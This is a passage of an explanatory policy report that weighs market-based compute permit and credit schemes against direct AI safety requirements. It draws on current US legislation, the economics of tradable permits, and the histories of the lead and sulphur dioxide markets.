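# Whether market-based compute credit schemes can substitute for direct safety requirements

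## Compute permits, credits and direct safety requirements

Under a compute credit scheme, a regulator limits the total computing power that developers may use to train advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, issues rights that add up to that limit, and lets developers buy and sell them. The European Union has run a market of this kind for carbon emissions since 2005. Legislators who worry about AI have so far mostly used direct safety requirements instead, ordering each developer to assess its own models, publish its safety plans and report accidents.

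People ask whether compute credits could replace direct safety requirements because computing power is easier to measure than danger. No instrument measures how dangerous a model is, and existing tests leave a lot to the tester's judgement. Computing power is invoiced, and Christoph (2026) points out in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* that cloud companies already log usage down to the GPU-hour (one AI chip running for one hour), which he compares with measuring carbon at the smokestack. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, also observes that a developer can estimate the computing power for a model before training starts and an inspector can verify it afterwards, whereas a safety test needs a model to test. The paper warns, however, that computing power is an imprecise guide to harm, so whether credits can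 replace safety requirements depends a lot on how closely computing power tracks danger.

### The terms

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one calculation on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Pistillo and colleagues compare training compute to the distance a car has travelled, whereas a chip's operations per second are like the car's speed. The largest training runs are approaching 10^27 FLOP, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited in *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026).

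A compute permit is a tradable right to use one unit of training compute under a cap. The unit would have to be large to be practical. If one permit covered 10^24 FLOP, a developer planning a run of 2×10^26 FLOP would need 200 of them. The cap is the total number of permits that the regulator issues for a period, so a cap of 5,000 such permits for one year would hold all the training runs under the scheme to 5×10^27 FLOP between them. (The phrase "compute cap" has another use. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* proposes a ban on developing any AI system above a set size. That is a direct limit on each system, and no developer could buy its way past it.)

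A credit is a tradable unit that a regulator awards for a verified reduction or safety measure, and that a developer can use in place of a permit. If the regulator expects a certain kind of model to take 300 permits' worth of compute and a developer uses only 250, the developer might earn 50 credits. A developer might also earn 20 credits for moving its model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy the model, into a facility that passes a security audit. Credits limit compute less strictly than permits do. Bornstein and Bedi note that a pure credit programme has no ceiling, because every new firm that comes in under the baseline earns more credits. In a mixed scheme, each credit lets compute rise one unit above the cap unless the regulator withholds a matching permit. When a credit rewards a security measure, someone also has to decide how much extra training compute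 that measure is worth.

A direct safety requirement is a rule that each developer must meet itself and cannot pay to avoid, such as a mandatory test, a security standard or a limit on a training run. For example, California's law on frontier AI (the most advanced models) requires developers to report critical safety incidents. A developer that has lost control of a model must report it, and cannot pay a competitor for extra compliance instead.

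### The life of a permit

Take the 5,000 permits above and two invented developers, Alder and Birch. The regulator first has to get the permits into their hands. It can hold an auction, which raises money; Christoph would spend it partly on audit capacity in countries that lack any. Or it can give permits away, as many carbon markets do, largely to stop firms from moving abroad. Bornstein and Bedi set out the two usual formulas for free allocation. Under "grandfathering", developer *i* receives

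A_i = γ × H_i,

where H_i is its past use and γ is a fraction below one. If Alder used 2,000 permits' worth of compute in the base period and γ is 0.9, it gets 1,800. Under "benchmarking" it receives

A_i = O_i × B × C_i,

where O_i is its output, B is the amount of pollution the regulator allows per unit of output, and C_i is an adjustment that can favour or penalise particular firms.

Benchmarking works for steel because output is easy to measure in tonnes, but it is much less clear what would count as output in AI training. Counting models would reward developers for making lots of small ones, and counting capability would bring back the measurement problem that made compute attractive. The formula also puts no limit on output, so total permits grow with the industry unless the regulator scales everyone's share down to fit the cap.

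Firms can then trade permits. Alder holds 1,800 permits and wants to do a run that needs 2,300, so it buys 500 from Birch, which has found a way to train its next model with less compute. The trade leaves total compute unchanged, and both firms prefer it to no deal. Most schemes also let firms bank spare permits for later years, which means that compute in any one year can exceed that year's cap. This is a particular concern if the worry is about one very large run, because a developer could save permits for three years and use them all on that run.

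The regulator monitors compute use during the year. Christoph suggests random audits with escalating penalties to make compliance cheaper than evasion without watching every run in real time. He notes that the most likely way for developers to evade the scheme is to split a run into pieces that each fall below the scheme's size threshold.

At the end of the period, each developer surrenders permits equal to the compute it used, and the regulator cancels them. A developer with too few permits pays a fine for each missing one. If the fine is lower than the market price of a permit, developers will pay it instead of buying permits, and the cap will no longer limit compute use. Regulators can prevent this by also deducting the missing permits from the developer's allocation for the next year.

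Penalising excess use afterwards, through a fine or a deduction from later permits, suits carbon better than AI. One excess tonne of carbon dioxide is much like any other, so a cut next year roughly makes up for it. An excess training run produces a model that still exists after the developer has been penalised. A regulator worried about catastrophe would therefore probably want developers to hold the permits before the run starts. This is feasible because developers can estimate compute in advance, but it makes the permit more like a licence.

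Nowhere in this cycle does anyone check whether Alder's model is safe.

### Three meanings of "substitute"

The claim that a permit market could substitute for direct requirements has three possible meanings, and evidence for one can be useless for another.

The boldest claim for a compute permit market is that it achieves the same safety outcome as direct requirements at lower cost. If this is right, a government could repeal its testing and security rules, leave the cap on compute in place, and expect no more harm than before. This requires a unit of compute to be about equally dangerous whoever uses it. Suppose one company, Birch, guards its model weights well and another, Alder, does not. If Birch sells Alder 500 permits, the danger rises even though total compute stays the same.

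A more modest claim is that a compute market can achieve part of what direct safety requirements achieve. A tight cap could plausibly delay the most capable models or leave fewer developers able to build them, which might be very valuable. It would do little to stop a thief from copying an existing model. If so, a government that repealed its direct rules would lose some protection, and advocates of repeal should estimate how much.

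The weakest version of the substitution claim is that a permit market is useful only alongside direct rules. Developers still have to test and report, and the permit price adds some pressure. This may well be a good policy, but it doesn't substitute for direct safety requirements.

The people who propose these markets mostly make only the weak claim that markets can supplement direct safety requirements. Christoph, whose permits would cost less for developers with better safeguards, calls his scheme "one layer" among several, alongside evaluations, incident reporting and rules for particular applications. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) discuss insurance, auditing, procurement and due diligence rather than permits, and say explicitly that they do not claim market forces alone can protect society. Bornstein and Bedi want to cap the compute used to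 run AI models for customers, but their goals are to save energy and help smaller firms.

Christoph leans in places towards the stronger claim that credits can replace direct requirements. He says that trading lets firms comply at the lowest cost and avoids "the rigidity of prescriptive rules", which go out of date. He also concludes that imperfect pricing is better than no pricing. That may be true, but it compares a market with nothing. Judging whether a market can substitute for direct rules, which several governments now have, requires comparing it with those rules.

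### Where the law stands in December 2026

No jurisdiction appears to run a compute permit market. The idea exists in proposals like the ones above.

Compute futures, which are easy to confuse with compute permits, are contracts whose value follows the rental price of popular AI chips. The exchange operators CME Group and Intercontinental Exchange want to list them, as Hindustan Times' *AI compute is the new oil—and needs a new market* describes. The contracts would let a firm protect itself against rising rents, but they would not grant a legal right to train a model or limit how much compute anyone uses. They are not trading yet. CME postponed its planned 5 October launch, and Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* reports that regulators had not approved the contracts. In August the US futures regulator asked for public comment on such contracts and noted, according to Mondaq's *CFTC Seeks Comment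 On Listing Of Compute Derivatives*, that compute may not yet be standardised or interchangeable enough for a derivatives market. A permit scheme would partly avoid this problem because the regulator would define the unit.

Governments have adopted compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first, at 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order on taking office in 2025. Article 51(2) of the EU's AI Act of June 2024 sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Pistillo and colleagues say the EU and US thresholds are meant to trigger reports, capability evaluations and incident monitoring. They think a threshold should be used to pick out models for a closer look.

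California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. According to the statutory text on the legal database Counsel Stack, this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further rounds of training that adjust a finished model), so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by doing the later training separately. The law's main duty, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, is that developers above the threshold with revenues over $500 million must write, publish and follow a framework for dealing with catastrophic harms. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law also requires transparency and incident reports and protects whistleblowers.

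New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the governor negotiated amendments to align it with California's law, and that the state's financial regulator will write and enforce the detailed rules. Both laws use a 10^26 compute threshold and a $500 million revenue test, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) says the revenue test replaced an earlier test based on compute cost. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office groups a related Illinois statute, SB 315, with the California and New York laws as a frontier-safety measure.

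None of these thresholds limits a developer's total training compute. A developer that trains ten models at 2×10^26 FLOP each must complete the paperwork for all ten, but may then start an eleventh. A cap of 2×10^27 FLOP on the total would make the eleventh illegal regardless of its paperwork. Thresholds and caps can coexist, and Christoph would use a threshold to decide which runs need permits.

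The state laws are also fairly lenient for direct requirements. A developer must publish a plan, follow it and report what goes wrong, but it writes the plan itself. Some bills would impose stronger requirements. The main federal one, the FRONTIER Act, would apply to models above the same threshold of 10^26 operations. According to a summary from the office of Trahan, a co-sponsor, the biggest developers (revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years) would have to retain a licensed outside verifier with access to unredacted records. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days provisionally and up to 90 days under a final order, which the Secretary could renew on fresh findings. Defying such an order could bring penalties of up to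 $10 million per violation per day. The bill would also bar states from imposing new obligations on the same subjects. Other bills go further, including one from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar that would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

Congress has passed none of this. The FRONTIER Act went to committee on 23 July, the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action as of September. The November election gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill so that it would override only weaker state laws, and may go ahead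 without her Republican co-author. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Binding federal AI safety rules have an uncertain chance of becoming law. President Trump opposes them, and overriding his veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, as the podcaster Rob Wiblin notes in a post that argues for much stricter regulation. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, supporters would still need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Restrictions on exporting AI chips to China have better odds. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three such bills to the annual defence package. A federal permit market would presumably also need a statute, and would face the same veto.

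## Tradable permits against equal mandated cuts

The main argument for tradable permits is that they limit total compute use to a given level at the lowest cost. Giving up computing power costs some developers more than others. One may be able to train much the same model with less compute, while another would have to delay a product. If a regulator orders both to cut by the same amount, the second spends a lot on cuts that the first could have made cheaply. If they can trade permits, the second can pay the first to make those cuts instead.

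Dales (1968), in *Pollution, Property and Prices*, was one of the first economists to propose tradable permits, under the name "markets in pollution rights". Others at the time wanted a tax on each unit of pollution. *Efficiency without Optimality*, a history of both approaches, credits William Baumol and Wallace Oates with showing in 1971 that a uniform tax is cost-effective. Montgomery (1972), in *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs*, showed that permits are also cost-effective.

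### The cheapest way to share out a cut

Suppose developer *i* cuts its training compute by q_i units at a cost of C_i(q_i). A regulator that wants a total cut of Q at the lowest cost has to solve this problem:

minimise C_1(q_1) + C_2(q_2) + … + C_n(q_n), subject to q_1 + q_2 + … + q_n = Q.

The first-order condition is

C_i′(q_i) = λ for every developer *i*,

where C_i′ is the developer's marginal cost of reduction (the cost of cutting one more unit) and λ is the cost of tightening the total by one unit. To see why the marginal costs must be equal, imagine that one developer's last unit cost 60 and another's cost 20. Moving one unit of cutting from the first to the second would save about 40 and leave the total unchanged. Savings like this run out only when everyone's marginal cost is the same.

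A regulator could simply order the right cuts if it knew every developer's costs. It doesn't, and developers would have a reason to exaggerate if it asked. A permit market gets round this. Say a developer would use u_i units without the scheme and receives a_i free permits. At a permit price of p, its total bill is

C_i(q_i) + p(u_i − q_i − a_i),

where a negative second term means that it has permits to sell. The bill is lowest when C_i′(q_i) = p. Every developer faces the same price, so they all end up with the same marginal cost, and the regulator never has to learn what anyone's costs are. The free allocation a_i is a constant, so it changes who gets richer but not who cuts. Tietenberg (2003) calls this corollary, which he attributes to Montgomery, "rather remarkable".

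In a hypothetical example, two labs, A and B, would each use 100 units of compute without a limit, and each permit covers one unit. The regulator wants to cut their combined use by 40 units, so it issues 160 permits and gives each lab 80. When a lab has cut q units, its marginal cost of cutting is q million dollars for A and 3q million for B. The total cost of cutting q units is therefore q²/2 million dollars for A and 3q²/2 million for B.

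If each lab has to cut 20 units, A spends 200 and B spends 600, for a total of 800. The last unit costs A 20 and B 60, so both can gain by trading. With trading, cuts shift from B to A until their marginal costs match, with A cutting 30 units and B cutting 10 at a permit price of 30. A spends 450 on its cuts and B spends 150. The total is 600, a quarter less than before, and the two labs still use 160 units of compute between them.

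Both labs do better than under equal cuts. A spends 250 on cutting 10 units more than it had to, then sells the 10 spare permits to B for 300, so it gains 50. B pays 300 for the permits but saves 450 by cutting less, so it gains 150.

The size of the saving depends heavily on how much the labs' costs differ. If their marginal costs are aq and bq, trading saves a fraction ((b − a)/(b + a))² of what equal cuts would cost. The saving is a quarter when B's costs are three times A's, about two thirds when they are ten times A's, and less than 1% when they are only 20% higher. Frontier developers buy similar chips and use broadly similar methods, so their costs may be fairly close, and trading would then save little. But developers don't publish these costs, and a lab with a real lead in training efficiency could have much lower ones.

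Montero (2009), in *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets*, simulated two wastewater plants and three pulp and paper mills on a stretch of the Bío-Bío River in Chile. Holding all five to the same concentration of waste would cost them $11.7 million a year. A permit auction designed to protect the river equally well would cut their clean-up costs to $3.8 million. The plants would also pay about $2.5 million for permits, and one would pay more overall than under the uniform limit.

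If the regulator auctioned the 160 compute permits, the labs would make the same cuts at the same permit price, but A would pay 2,100 for its 70 permits and B would pay 2,700 for its 90. Both would be far worse off than under equal mandated cuts, even though the cuts themselves would cost less, so developers would probably rather accept quotas than auctioned permits. The auction revenue would still be available for other uses. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) discusses "Plan A", a scenario by Larsen and colleagues in which countries cap the production of compute and robots, sell permits to the highest bidder and pay out the revenue as a citizen's dividend. The paper points out that a narrow group of owners would still hold the machines.

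### Conditions for the result

The least-cost result assumes that every unit does equal harm, whoever uses it. This is doubtful for compute. It is also a problem in pollution markets, because a factory upstream of a town does more damage than one downstream. Montgomery studied two kinds of licence for such cases. According to Krupnick and Oates, his "pollution licences" would probably involve high transaction costs. His "emissions licences" are simpler to trade, but they reach the lowest cost only if the initial allocation meets a very restrictive condition, which is sometimes impossible. A regulator that wanted compute permits to reflect several kinds of danger might well face a similar choice between a complicated market and a simpler one that might not reach the lowest cost.

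Permit trading also depends on effective monitoring. Southern California's RECLAIM programme created markets for nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide but not for volatile organic compounds. Montero (2005), in *Pollution markets with imperfectly observed emissions*, attributes this largely to the difficulty of monitoring small and varied sources. He considers a second-best scheme in which firms trade a proxy instead, such as a plant's maximum possible emissions. Compute is easier to measure, but it is only a proxy for danger, so a compute market would still be second best in the same sense.

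Transaction costs also have to be low. Brokers' fees would be trivial compared with the cost of a frontier training run, but finding a willing seller might be difficult. Montero notes that a permit scheme on the Fox River in Wisconsin produced only one documented trade, despite supposedly large potential savings.

### A market with very few traders

The permit price leads firms to the cheapest cuts only if no firm can manipulate it. That condition is hard to meet in frontier AI, which Christoph describes as concentrated in a handful of firms and Bornstein and Bedi call an oligopoly.

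Hahn (1982), in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights*, worked out what a single powerful firm would do. In his model, which Montero sets out in his survey, one large firm trades with a fringe of small firms that take the price as given. The large firm chooses how many permits, x, to sell, and it knows that selling more will lower the price. It maximises p(x)x − C_m(q_m), where q_m is its own cut and the price equals the fringe's marginal cost, C_f′(q_f). The first-order condition is

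C_f′(q_f) − x C_f″(q_f) = C_m′(q_m).

The term x C_f″(q_f) is the revenue the large firm loses on its other sales when it sells one more permit. Because of this loss, the firm stops selling while the fringe's marginal cost is still above its own. A large buyer buys too little, to keep the price down. The distortion disappears only if the large firm starts with exactly the permits it would hold in a competitive market, because then it has nothing to trade. Chavez and Stranlund (2003) conclude that under market power the initial allocation always has some influence on who emits, so Montgomery's corollary no longer holds.

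If A sets the permit price in the two-lab example, and B represents many small labs that accept it, A does best by selling 5.7 permits instead of 10. Figures below are in units of compute or millions of dollars.

| | Equal cuts | Competitive trading | A sets the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's cut | 20 | 30 | 25.7 |
| B's cut | 20 | 10 | 14.3 |
| Permit price | none | 30 | 42.9 |
| A's cost after selling permits | 200 | 150 | 86 |
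| B's cost after buying permits | 600 | 450 | 551 |
| Total cost | 800 | 600 | 637 |

Market power eliminates 37 of the 200 that trading could have saved, and lab B does much worse than in a competitive market. The two labs still use 160 units of compute in total, so this kind of market power affects cost and fairness more than safety.

The outcome is worse if A would profit from B's failure. By refusing to sell any permits, A gives up about 114 (its costs rise from 86 back to 200). It will refuse if holding B to 80 units earns it more than that from customers. If the largest training run decides who leads the market, keeping a few extra units from B could easily be worth that much to A. A could also buy permits it doesn't need. Malik (2001), in *Further Results on Permit Markets with Market Power and Cheating*, shows that a firm with market power may hold more permits than it needs, which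 effectively retires them.

Hoarding permits reduces the amount of compute in use, which a regulator who cared only about the total might welcome. But if permits can be banked, the hoarder can still use them later. Hoarding would also leave fewer independent developers, which is a safety concern for anyone worried about concentration of power.

In 1989, Misiolek and Elder described the tactic of withholding permits from rivals, but Montero doubts that it changes trading much. In his numerical example, a firm with power over both permits and products has a reason to withhold permits, but also a reason to cut its own output to keep product prices high, which leaves it with spare permits. Together with a change in how price-taking firms respond to the permit price, this cancels out the withholding exactly, although he says the exact result is partly specific to his set-up. A developer racing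 to build the most capable model seems less likely to hold back its own output, so the offsetting effect would probably be weaker in AI.

Hahn's model also has only one dominant firm, whereas frontier AI has several and only a small fringe. Economic theory is weakest on markets of this kind. Montero discusses a model by Malueg and Yates in which every firm is strategic. Buyers understate what they would pay and sellers overstate what they need, so firms still trade permits, but fewer than would be efficient. But the model restricts how firms can bid. Montero thinks that without this restriction there would most probably be several equilibria, one of them perfectly competitive, which makes the outcome hard to predict.

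Letting firms bank permits for later use makes a large seller more powerful. In a simulation by Liski and Montero, a firm that starts with the entire stock of storable permits pushes the initial price 55% above the competitive level and raises total costs by 28%. A large buyer that starts with no stock raises costs by only 7%, because other firms expect it to buy more permits later and hold out for a higher price. The risk of a powerful seller is a reason not to allocate permits by past use if that would leave the leading developer with more than it needs.

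Evidence from real permit markets is mostly reassuring about market power. Four firms received 43% of the permits in the US sulphur market for 1995–99, yet the two studies that Montero reviews found no signs of market power. Neither study formally compared prices with marginal costs, however. The evidence is less clear for Southern California's nitrogen oxide market, where Kolstad and Wolak found that power companies used high permit prices to justify higher bids in the electricity market. But none of these companies was racing the others to build a technology that might dominate the industry, so AI developers could have much more to gain from shutting each other out.

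A regulator could design the auction to discourage manipulation. In Montero's proposed scheme, each winner pays the cost that its permits impose on the other bidders, which makes honest bidding the best strategy even for a cartel. But a developer's honest bid could include the value of keeping a rival out. A limit on how many permits one developer can hold would address hoarding more directly, as would an expiry date on unused permits, although expiry would rule out banking.

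Direct rules can entrench big firms too. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes a study by Ryan of the US cement industry, where the 1990 clean-air amendments raised the cost of entering the market. In one simulation, which starts with one large and one small established firm, those firms do better under the stricter rules because higher costs keep newcomers out. The share of time the market has just two active firms rises from 4% to 11%. Ryan could not compute results for markets with five or more firms, so these are rough bounds. The revenue tests in California and New York avoid some of this problem. A permit scheme could similarly exempt small runs, but a newcomer that wanted to reach the frontier would still have to buy permits, quite possibly from the companies it hoped to overtake.

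### A fixed total or a fixed price

A government could also tax compute instead of capping it. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman examined when a regulator should fix a price and when it should fix a quantity. If the regulator knew all the costs and benefits, the choice wouldn't matter, since a tax of 30 per unit would make labs A and B cut exactly 40 units. But the regulator has to commit before it knows what the cuts will cost, so fixing the quantity leaves the cost uncertain, while fixing the price leaves the total cut uncertain.

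Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a price over a quantity is

Δ = σ²B″/(2C″²) + σ²/(2C″).

Here σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost, and C″ is how fast marginal cost rises as firms cut more. B″ is how fast the marginal benefit of cutting changes, and it is negative because the first cuts prevent the most harm. The term σ²/(2C″) is the saving from flexibility, because under a tax, firms cut less when cutting turns out to be expensive and more when it turns out to be cheap. The term σ²B″/(2C″²) is the loss from letting the total amount cut vary. A quantity is better than a price if and only if marginal benefit falls faster than marginal cost rises (−B″ > C″).

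Labs A and B together have a marginal cost of 0.75 times their total cut, so C″ is 0.75. Suppose the regulator's estimate of marginal cost is equally likely to be 6 too high or 6 too low. Under a tax of 30, the labs will cut 48 units if cutting is cheaper than expected and 32 if it is more expensive. Compared with a fixed cut, this flexibility saves 24 on average. If each further unit of cutting is worth 0.25 less than the one before, the variation reduces average benefits by only 8, so the tax is better by 16. If harm rises steeply, so that each further unit is worth 3 less than the one before, the variation reduces average benefits by 96, and the fixed quantity is better by 72.

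If AI becomes catastrophically dangerous past some amount of compute, a cap is better than a tax. Weitzman notes that when benefits change sharply around a particular quantity, missing it even slightly causes a large loss.

Uncertainty about the benefits doesn't appear in the formula, so ignorance about how dangerous AI is doesn't by itself favour either instrument. The exception is when costs and benefits are correlated, which seems quite likely for compute. Developers would find it most expensive to cut compute when extra compute was producing the biggest gains in capability, which is probably also when cutting it would most improve safety. A tax would let them keep using the compute at that point. Weitzman finds that such a positive correlation favours quantity limits.

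*Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) extends the framework to several jurisdictions that interact strategically. If their uncertainties are independent, each should still choose its instrument by comparing the slopes of its own marginal benefits and costs.

Comparing a cap with a tax leaves open whether firms should be able to trade under the cap. When Weitzman compares prices with quantities for many producers, he gives each firm a separate quota, which is a mandated cut. Prices do relatively better as the number of firms with independent costs grows, because a price leads firms with lower costs to make more of the cuts. Frontier AI has few developers, so this advantage may be small. Weitzman adds in a footnote that when many firms produce an identical output, it would be better still to fix the total and let a market divide it, as Dales suggested.

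The case for trading depends heavily on the regulated goods being identical. Williams shows in *Prices vs Quantities vs Tradable Quantities* that fixed quotas can beat tradable ones if the goods are not perfect substitutes, even if the regulator adjusts the exchange rate between them for expected benefits. When the benefits are independent of each other, tradable quotas are never the best instrument. For example, if harm rises steeply with pollution in each of two separate lakes, extra pollution in one does more damage than the matching reduction in the other prevents, so a trade that saves the firms money can still leave society worse off overall. If the danger from lab A's compute is similarly separate from the danger from lab B's, this is a serious objection to trading.

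The right limit also depends on what makes danger jump. A cap on total compute is right if danger jumps when the whole industry's compute passes some level. But if it jumps when any single training run passes some size, the regulator should limit the size of each run, and no developer should be able to buy permission to exceed that limit.

### The case for mandates

Under equal mandates, the regulator knows in advance how much compute each developer will use. Lab B uses 80 units with mandated cuts but 90 with trading, and the regulator learns the higher figure only after the permits have been traded. This matters if B, like Alder, discussed earlier, guards its model weights badly.

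Weitzman describes an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aeroplane flights. Ordering each airline to supply some of the planes would be inefficient, because their costs vary. He thinks that it would still be much better than naming a price and hoping, because too few planes would mean disaster. (A tradable obligation to supply flights might do even better, if there were time to organise one.)

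Mandates can also be simpler to enforce. Weitzman observes that a regulator can't easily measure how much pollution seeps into the ground from an open-pit mine, but can check whether the mine has installed the required equipment. The security of model weights looks similar, since no instrument measures the risk of theft, but an auditor can check who has access to the servers. A permit scheme also needs a registry, an allocation formula and someone to police the trading. Oates and Baumol, early advocates of pollution taxes, thought the practicality of auctioning pollution rights "rather limited". Carbon markets have since shown that this was too pessimistic, though they took years to build.

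People also object to purchased exemptions. Christoph says trading would send scarce compute to its highest-value uses, but permits go to whoever will pay the most, which depends on wealth as well as need. Weitzman (1974), in *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective in Getting a Commodity*, compared prices with crude rationing as ways of getting a scarce good to those who need it most. Prices did better when needs varied widely, and rationing did better when needs were uniform or incomes were unequal, as they are between a university lab and a trillion-dollar company. The most profitable use of a permit also may not be the safest.

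Advocates of trading reply that uniform rules waste effort and age quickly. Equal cuts do waste effort, because lab A stops at 20 units, where another cut would cost it about 20, while lab B pays 60 for its last unit. A also has no reason to go further, whereas at a permit price of 30 it would profit from every additional unit it could cut for less than 30. But as Weitzman points out, a firm under a quota still wants to meet it as cheaply as possible, so mandates do give firms some reason to economise.

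How quickly a safety requirement goes out of date depends on how it is written. A rule that names a particular security product will go out of date fast. A requirement that a model withstand a determined attempt to steal it should last longer, although someone has to keep updating the test. A compute cap also needs updating, because developers keep learning to get more capability out of each unit of compute.

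If a government has already decided how much compute the industry may use, and a unit is about equally dangerous whichever lab uses it, trading is very likely better than ordering every lab to cut by the same amount. But none of the direct rules that governments have adopted so far is a compute quota. The two-lab calculation compares only the cost of reaching a fixed total of 160 units, so the saving of 200 is not a reason to drop a security audit or a safety test.

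## What emissions trading achieved, and the direct rules beside it

Governments have let firms trade pollution rights for more than forty years, and economists have studied several of these markets closely. Five are especially useful for thinking about compute permits: those for lead in American petrol, sulphur dioxide from American power plants, nitrogen oxides in Los Angeles, carbon dioxide in Europe, and mercury from American power plants.

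Roughly, trading has worked on its own when a pollutant mixes evenly, so that it doesn't matter which firm emits it, and governments have fallen back on direct rules when the harm is local or the substance is toxic. Lead is a clear exception, and some of these markets closed for reasons that had little to do with how well they worked.

### Lead in petrol

US refiners began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s because it stopped engines knocking cheaply. By the early 1980s there was strong evidence that lead in exhaust fumes lowered children's IQ and raised adults' blood pressure. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had set limits for individual refineries in 1979, but small refineries were struggling to comply, so in late 1982 the agency began to let refiners trade lead credits.

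*The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) describes how refiners could trade under an average limit of 1.1 grams of lead per gallon of leaded petrol. A refiner that averaged 0.9 grams over 100 million gallons had 20 million grams to spare, and could sell them to a refiner that averaged 1.3 grams over the same volume. This was closer to a credit scheme than to a cap, because total lead could rise if refiners made more leaded petrol.

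Refiners traded rights equal to about 7% of all lead in the third quarter of 1983 and over 50% by the second quarter of 1987. In 1985, shortly before it cut the limit to 0.5 grams and then to 0.1 grams, the EPA also let refiners bank rights, and they banked 10.6 billion grams. Newell and Rogers conclude that trading and banking saved hundreds of millions of dollars compared with uniform limits. The estimate of savings from trading is rough because the EPA collected no comprehensive data on permit prices and economists had to use anecdotal ones.

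How much trading did to reduce lead is much less clear. New cars from the 1975 model year onwards had catalytic converters, which lead destroys, so the EPA required those cars to run on unleaded petrol. It also made petrol stations stock unleaded, and made carmakers fit filler inlets too narrow for a leaded nozzle. Under these direct rules, demand for leaded petrol shrank as people scrapped their old cars. Unleaded petrol's share of the US market rose from 27.5% in 1977 to about 96% in 1991, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. Refiners Scramble to Meet Reformulated Gasoline Mandate* (1992). Newell and Rogers report that the limits on refineries accounted for about 36% of the fall in lead between 1979 and 1988. Some of that 36% came before trading began.

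Trading may have mattered more for the politics. In 1981 the Reagan White House announced a review of the lead rules that was widely expected to weaken them. The EPA tightened them instead, and Loeb's *Leading the Charge* describes how many refiners came to oppose deregulation. Newell and Rogers explain that several large refiners had already invested in replacing lead and would gain if their competitors had to do the same. Trading let these firms sell their spare rights and gave small refiners a way to comply. A compute market could similarly win over developers that train efficiently. If their support let a cap become law where a quota without trading would fail, the cap might do more good.

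There was also a lot of cheating and error in the lead market. The EPA defined refineries so broadly that service stations could earn credits by mixing alcohol into leaded petrol, which lowered the lead per gallon. About 300 of these blenders were reporting trades by the start of 1985, and twice as many a year later, compared with around 250 traditional refineries. Some firms claimed credits for petrol they had never made. Buyers could resell false credits several times before the EPA noticed, which made them very hard to trace. The EPA proposed $17.8 million in penalties up to 1986, and over $54 million in 1987 alone, once it had started auditing firms.

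Newell and Rogers think fixed allocations, or a shorter list of eligible traders, could have prevented much of this trouble. That is a point in favour of compute permits over compute credits. A regulator can check how many permits it has issued, but a credit for training a model with less compute than expected depends on a baseline that developers would have an incentive to exaggerate.

The market then ended on schedule, not because trading had failed. From 1988 each refinery had to meet the limit of 0.1 grams itself, and in 1996 the government banned lead in motor petrol. Trading cannot last when the goal is to eliminate something, because there is soon nothing left to trade. The EPA had estimated that a complete ban in 1988 would cost refiners an extra $149 million and bring benefits of $193 million to $635 million, but it waited because some older engines needed a little lead.

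Newell and Kerr (2003), in *Policy Induced Technology Adoption*, tracked when refineries installed technology that replaced lead between 1971 and 1995. The gap in adoption between low-cost and high-cost refineries was wider under trading than under individual limits, as theory predicts, since a high-cost firm can buy permits instead of equipment. But Newell and Rogers note that a rigid uniform standard might have led to more adoption overall, because it forces every firm to act. A regulator would probably want every developer to have equipment that protects model weights from theft, including those that find it expensive.

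### Sulphur dioxide from power plants

The Acid Rain Program is the most famous success of emissions trading. Each permit let a power plant emit one ton of sulphur dioxide. Trading began in 1995 with the 263 dirtiest generating units. In 2000 the programme expanded to about 3,200 units, with a cap of 8.95 million tons a year, half the 1980 level.

Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) report in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* that power plants' SO2 emissions fell by 36% between 1990 and 2004, even though generation from coal grew by 25%. Instruments monitored emissions continuously, and a firm had to pay $2,000 for every ton it emitted without a permit. Permits cost only about $100 in 1997, so almost every firm complied. Compute is easy to meter, so it suits this part of the design.

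The savings from trading depend heavily on the rule it is compared with. *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities* (Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues, 2000) estimated what it would cost each plant to cut its emissions, then worked out the cheapest way to meet the cap. Compared with a uniform limit on sulphur per unit of heat, trading could save $250 million a year in the first phase and $784 million a year in the second. The second figure is about 43% of what the uniform limit would have cost. Compared with a rule that forced plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from exhaust gases, trading could save almost $1.6 billion a year. About half of the saving over the scrubber rule would therefore come from letting firms choose their own method, which a well-written direct rule can also do.

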